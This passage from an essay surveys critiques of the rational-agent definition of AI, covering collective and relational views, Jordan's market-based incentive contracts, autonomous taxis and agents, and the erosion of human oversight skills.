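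Their example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed with a staff of about 150 and $1 billion from Microsoft. They estimated that OpenAI's ratio of money to people was about the same as that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. The comparison shows how few people directed a large investment, but Gosplan planned a whole economy, whereas OpenAI's customers could go to its competitors.

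Critics of autonomy start from the claim that intelligence is social. Early humans with modern bodies, for example, improved their tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering what they knew. Siddarth and colleagues added that even a student's preferences over one semester's possible course schedules can take more storage than all the world's computers have. A system therefore cannot store everything people want, and will often do better by communicating with them than by working alone.

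This shows that a complete list is impossible, but a short rule can sometimes replace a long list. For example, a student who refuses morning classes rules out a huge number of schedules in one sentence. The argument better supports having machines keep asking questions. Siddarth and colleagues credited Russell with a similar view, and observed that a machine that constantly checks with people is already less autonomous. They wanted to go further and let people discover their own goals by talking to one another.

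They proposed instead a variety of systems that complement people and let them help set goals. Their examples included Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, which by their account more than half of the country's 24 million citizens had used. They also praised AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at this and the results help medical researchers. AlphaFold came from DeepMind, one of the companies they were criticizing, so they did not object to everything such companies build. They admitted that they had no measure of the combined value of the projects they preferred.

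### Which objections apply to the rational agent?

| Objection | A system that largely avoids it | Does it apply to Russell and Norvig's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| AI should not imitate or replace people | AlphaFold | Not clearly, because the definition sets no human standard and does not choose the tasks |
| AI should not act without people | A phone camera | Yes, because the agent selects the actions and nothing requires a person's approval |
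| AI should not put decisions in one place | Wikipedia | Yes, because the definition scores one agent by one measure |

(The textbook's own sense of autonomy, learning from experience, is a different matter. A camera could learn its owner's tastes without taking any pictures by itself.)

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) criticized Russell and Norvig's four-way classification for treating an AI system as a single decision-maker, whether it thinks or acts and whether the standard is human or rational. Dignum added collective reasoning as a third standard, and added change as a third category alongside thinking and acting because AI systems alter the societies that use them. The proposal draws on feminist theory and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people's identity comes from their relationships with others.

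Dignum described rational agents as acting in their own perceived interests, but in the textbook the standard comes from outside the agent and could be the welfare of a whole town. Dignum's own proposal can also fit the textbook definition. It borrows a rule from medical ethics, under which breaking an ethical principle is justified if doing so will probably strengthen communal relationships. An agent could use the expected effect on relationships as its performance measure. The textbook definition doesn't cover how the town chooses the measure or who can challenge it later, and Dignum is right that these questions matter.

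### A market instead of a mind

*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) develops Jordan's collective view further in economic terms. It compares a language model to a culture, because a user is indirectly dealing with the vast number of people whose writing went into it. It models future AI systems on a market, in which people and machines exchange data and services and each wants something in return.

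Markets involve a kind of uncertainty that more data may not remove. In the ultrasound case, researchers could repeat the study with the new machine. But a supplier who knows that a product is bad has a reason to hide it. Jordan proposes designing contracts that reward suppliers for being honest.

As a made-up example, suppose a marketplace tests products before selling them. A bad product passes 5% of the time and a good one 80%, and passing is worth $1 million to the supplier. If testing is free, a supplier expects to make 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 from submitting a bad product, so suppliers submit many of them. If the supplier has to pay $60,000 for the test, a bad product loses $10,000 on average and a good one still makes $740,000. The fee removes the reason to submit bad products, even if nobody at the marketplace knows which products are good.

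Jordan cites a proof by Stephen Bates and colleagues that such contracts work exactly when their options can be expressed as e-values, quantities calculated from data that average no more than 1 if the product is bad. In the example, each dollar a supplier stakes on a bad product returns, on average, 0.05 × $1 million / $60,000, or about 83 cents.

Jordan still uses the concept of a rational agent, since the suppliers in this example maximize expected profit. But in his approach the engineer designs rules under which many agents with different goals reach an acceptable equilibrium, rather than one agent that finds the best action. In the 2024 lecture *An Alternative View on AI*, he said that intelligence lies as much in the overall system as in its individual agents. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) reports that he still holds this view and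 considers the focus on AGI and superintelligence a harmful distraction for young researchers.

### Is everything an agent anyway?

A defender of the rational-agent definition can reply that it already covers the critics' alternatives. A search engine is an agent that acts by displaying results, and a market is an environment with many agents. OASIS, the air-traffic prototype at Sydney, was intelligent infrastructure in Jordan's sense, and its designers built it from software agents that advised human controllers.

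This reply is right about the formalism, but it makes the definition less useful. Calling a search engine an agent does not help anyone decide how much control its user should have. A definition of success for one agent also does not specify what a good market is, because the agents in a market have conflicting interests.

Gardner and Baulin (2025) made a more radical criticism in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* They reserved true agency for living things that produce and maintain themselves. In their view, an AI system that seems to plan presents an "agentic facade", and words such as "belief" and "goal" add nothing to a description of the mathematical operations inside it. They wanted more research on world models, distributed systems and the computing abilities of physical materials.

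Newell and Dennett had already answered part of this criticism, since a word like "goal" can help people predict a system however it works internally. Gardner and Baulin make a better case when they warn that such words can lead researchers to expect human-like abilities that a system lacks. They also analysed the literature and found a persistent gap between critical theory and practical work, which they took as a sign that the agent paradigm is under strain. The gap could equally mean that people who build agents have not found the criticism useful.

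### Autonomous systems in 2026

Shneiderman wrote that most consumers and professionals "are not interested in computer autonomy". This now looks wrong, or at least too strong, since companies sell agents that complete long tasks and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. People may want the result more than the autonomy, as he suggested, but many are willing to give up control over the steps to get it.

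The taxis also differ from what Jordan expected, since they mostly rely on their own sensors and drive as separate cars among human drivers, not as parts of a centrally managed system. Shneiderman's prediction of regional control centres has proved more accurate. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, said in 2024 that its cars can ask remote staff about an unusual situation but remain in charge of the driving. For Brynjolfsson, such a car is a clear case of substitution, even if it drives very differently from a person.

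*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale on which AI can be a collaborator, an expert that leads while a person gives feedback, or a fully autonomous agent, and reports that no fully autonomous AI agents are in operation. It also separates autonomy, meaning how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, meaning how well it scores on tests. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, which are a poor substitute because a very capable agent may stop for approval at every step, while a weak one may run unattended.

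The complaint about a single decision-maker has adapted best to these systems, because critics can make it without rejecting agents. James Evans, a co-author of "How AI Fails Us", now expects billions of people to work with an even larger number of agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence will grow "like a city" and not as one enormous mind. They want institutions in which agents have defined roles and check one another, as judges and attorneys do in court. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring program. They point to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents, as evidence that some of this can happen without a large company in charge. But an open platform does not by itself spread power if most of its agents depend on models from a few companies.

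Human control has proved harder to keep than Shneiderman's diagram suggests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of AI erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. A programmer who approves an agent's changes all day may have full authority to reject them but gradually lose the skill to see which ones are wrong. Shneiderman listed this loss of skill among the difficult questions in 2020. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability, with designs that support critical judgement and workplace rules that keep skills in practice. A performance measure could include those skills, but one that counts only finished tasks does not reward an agent for preserving them.
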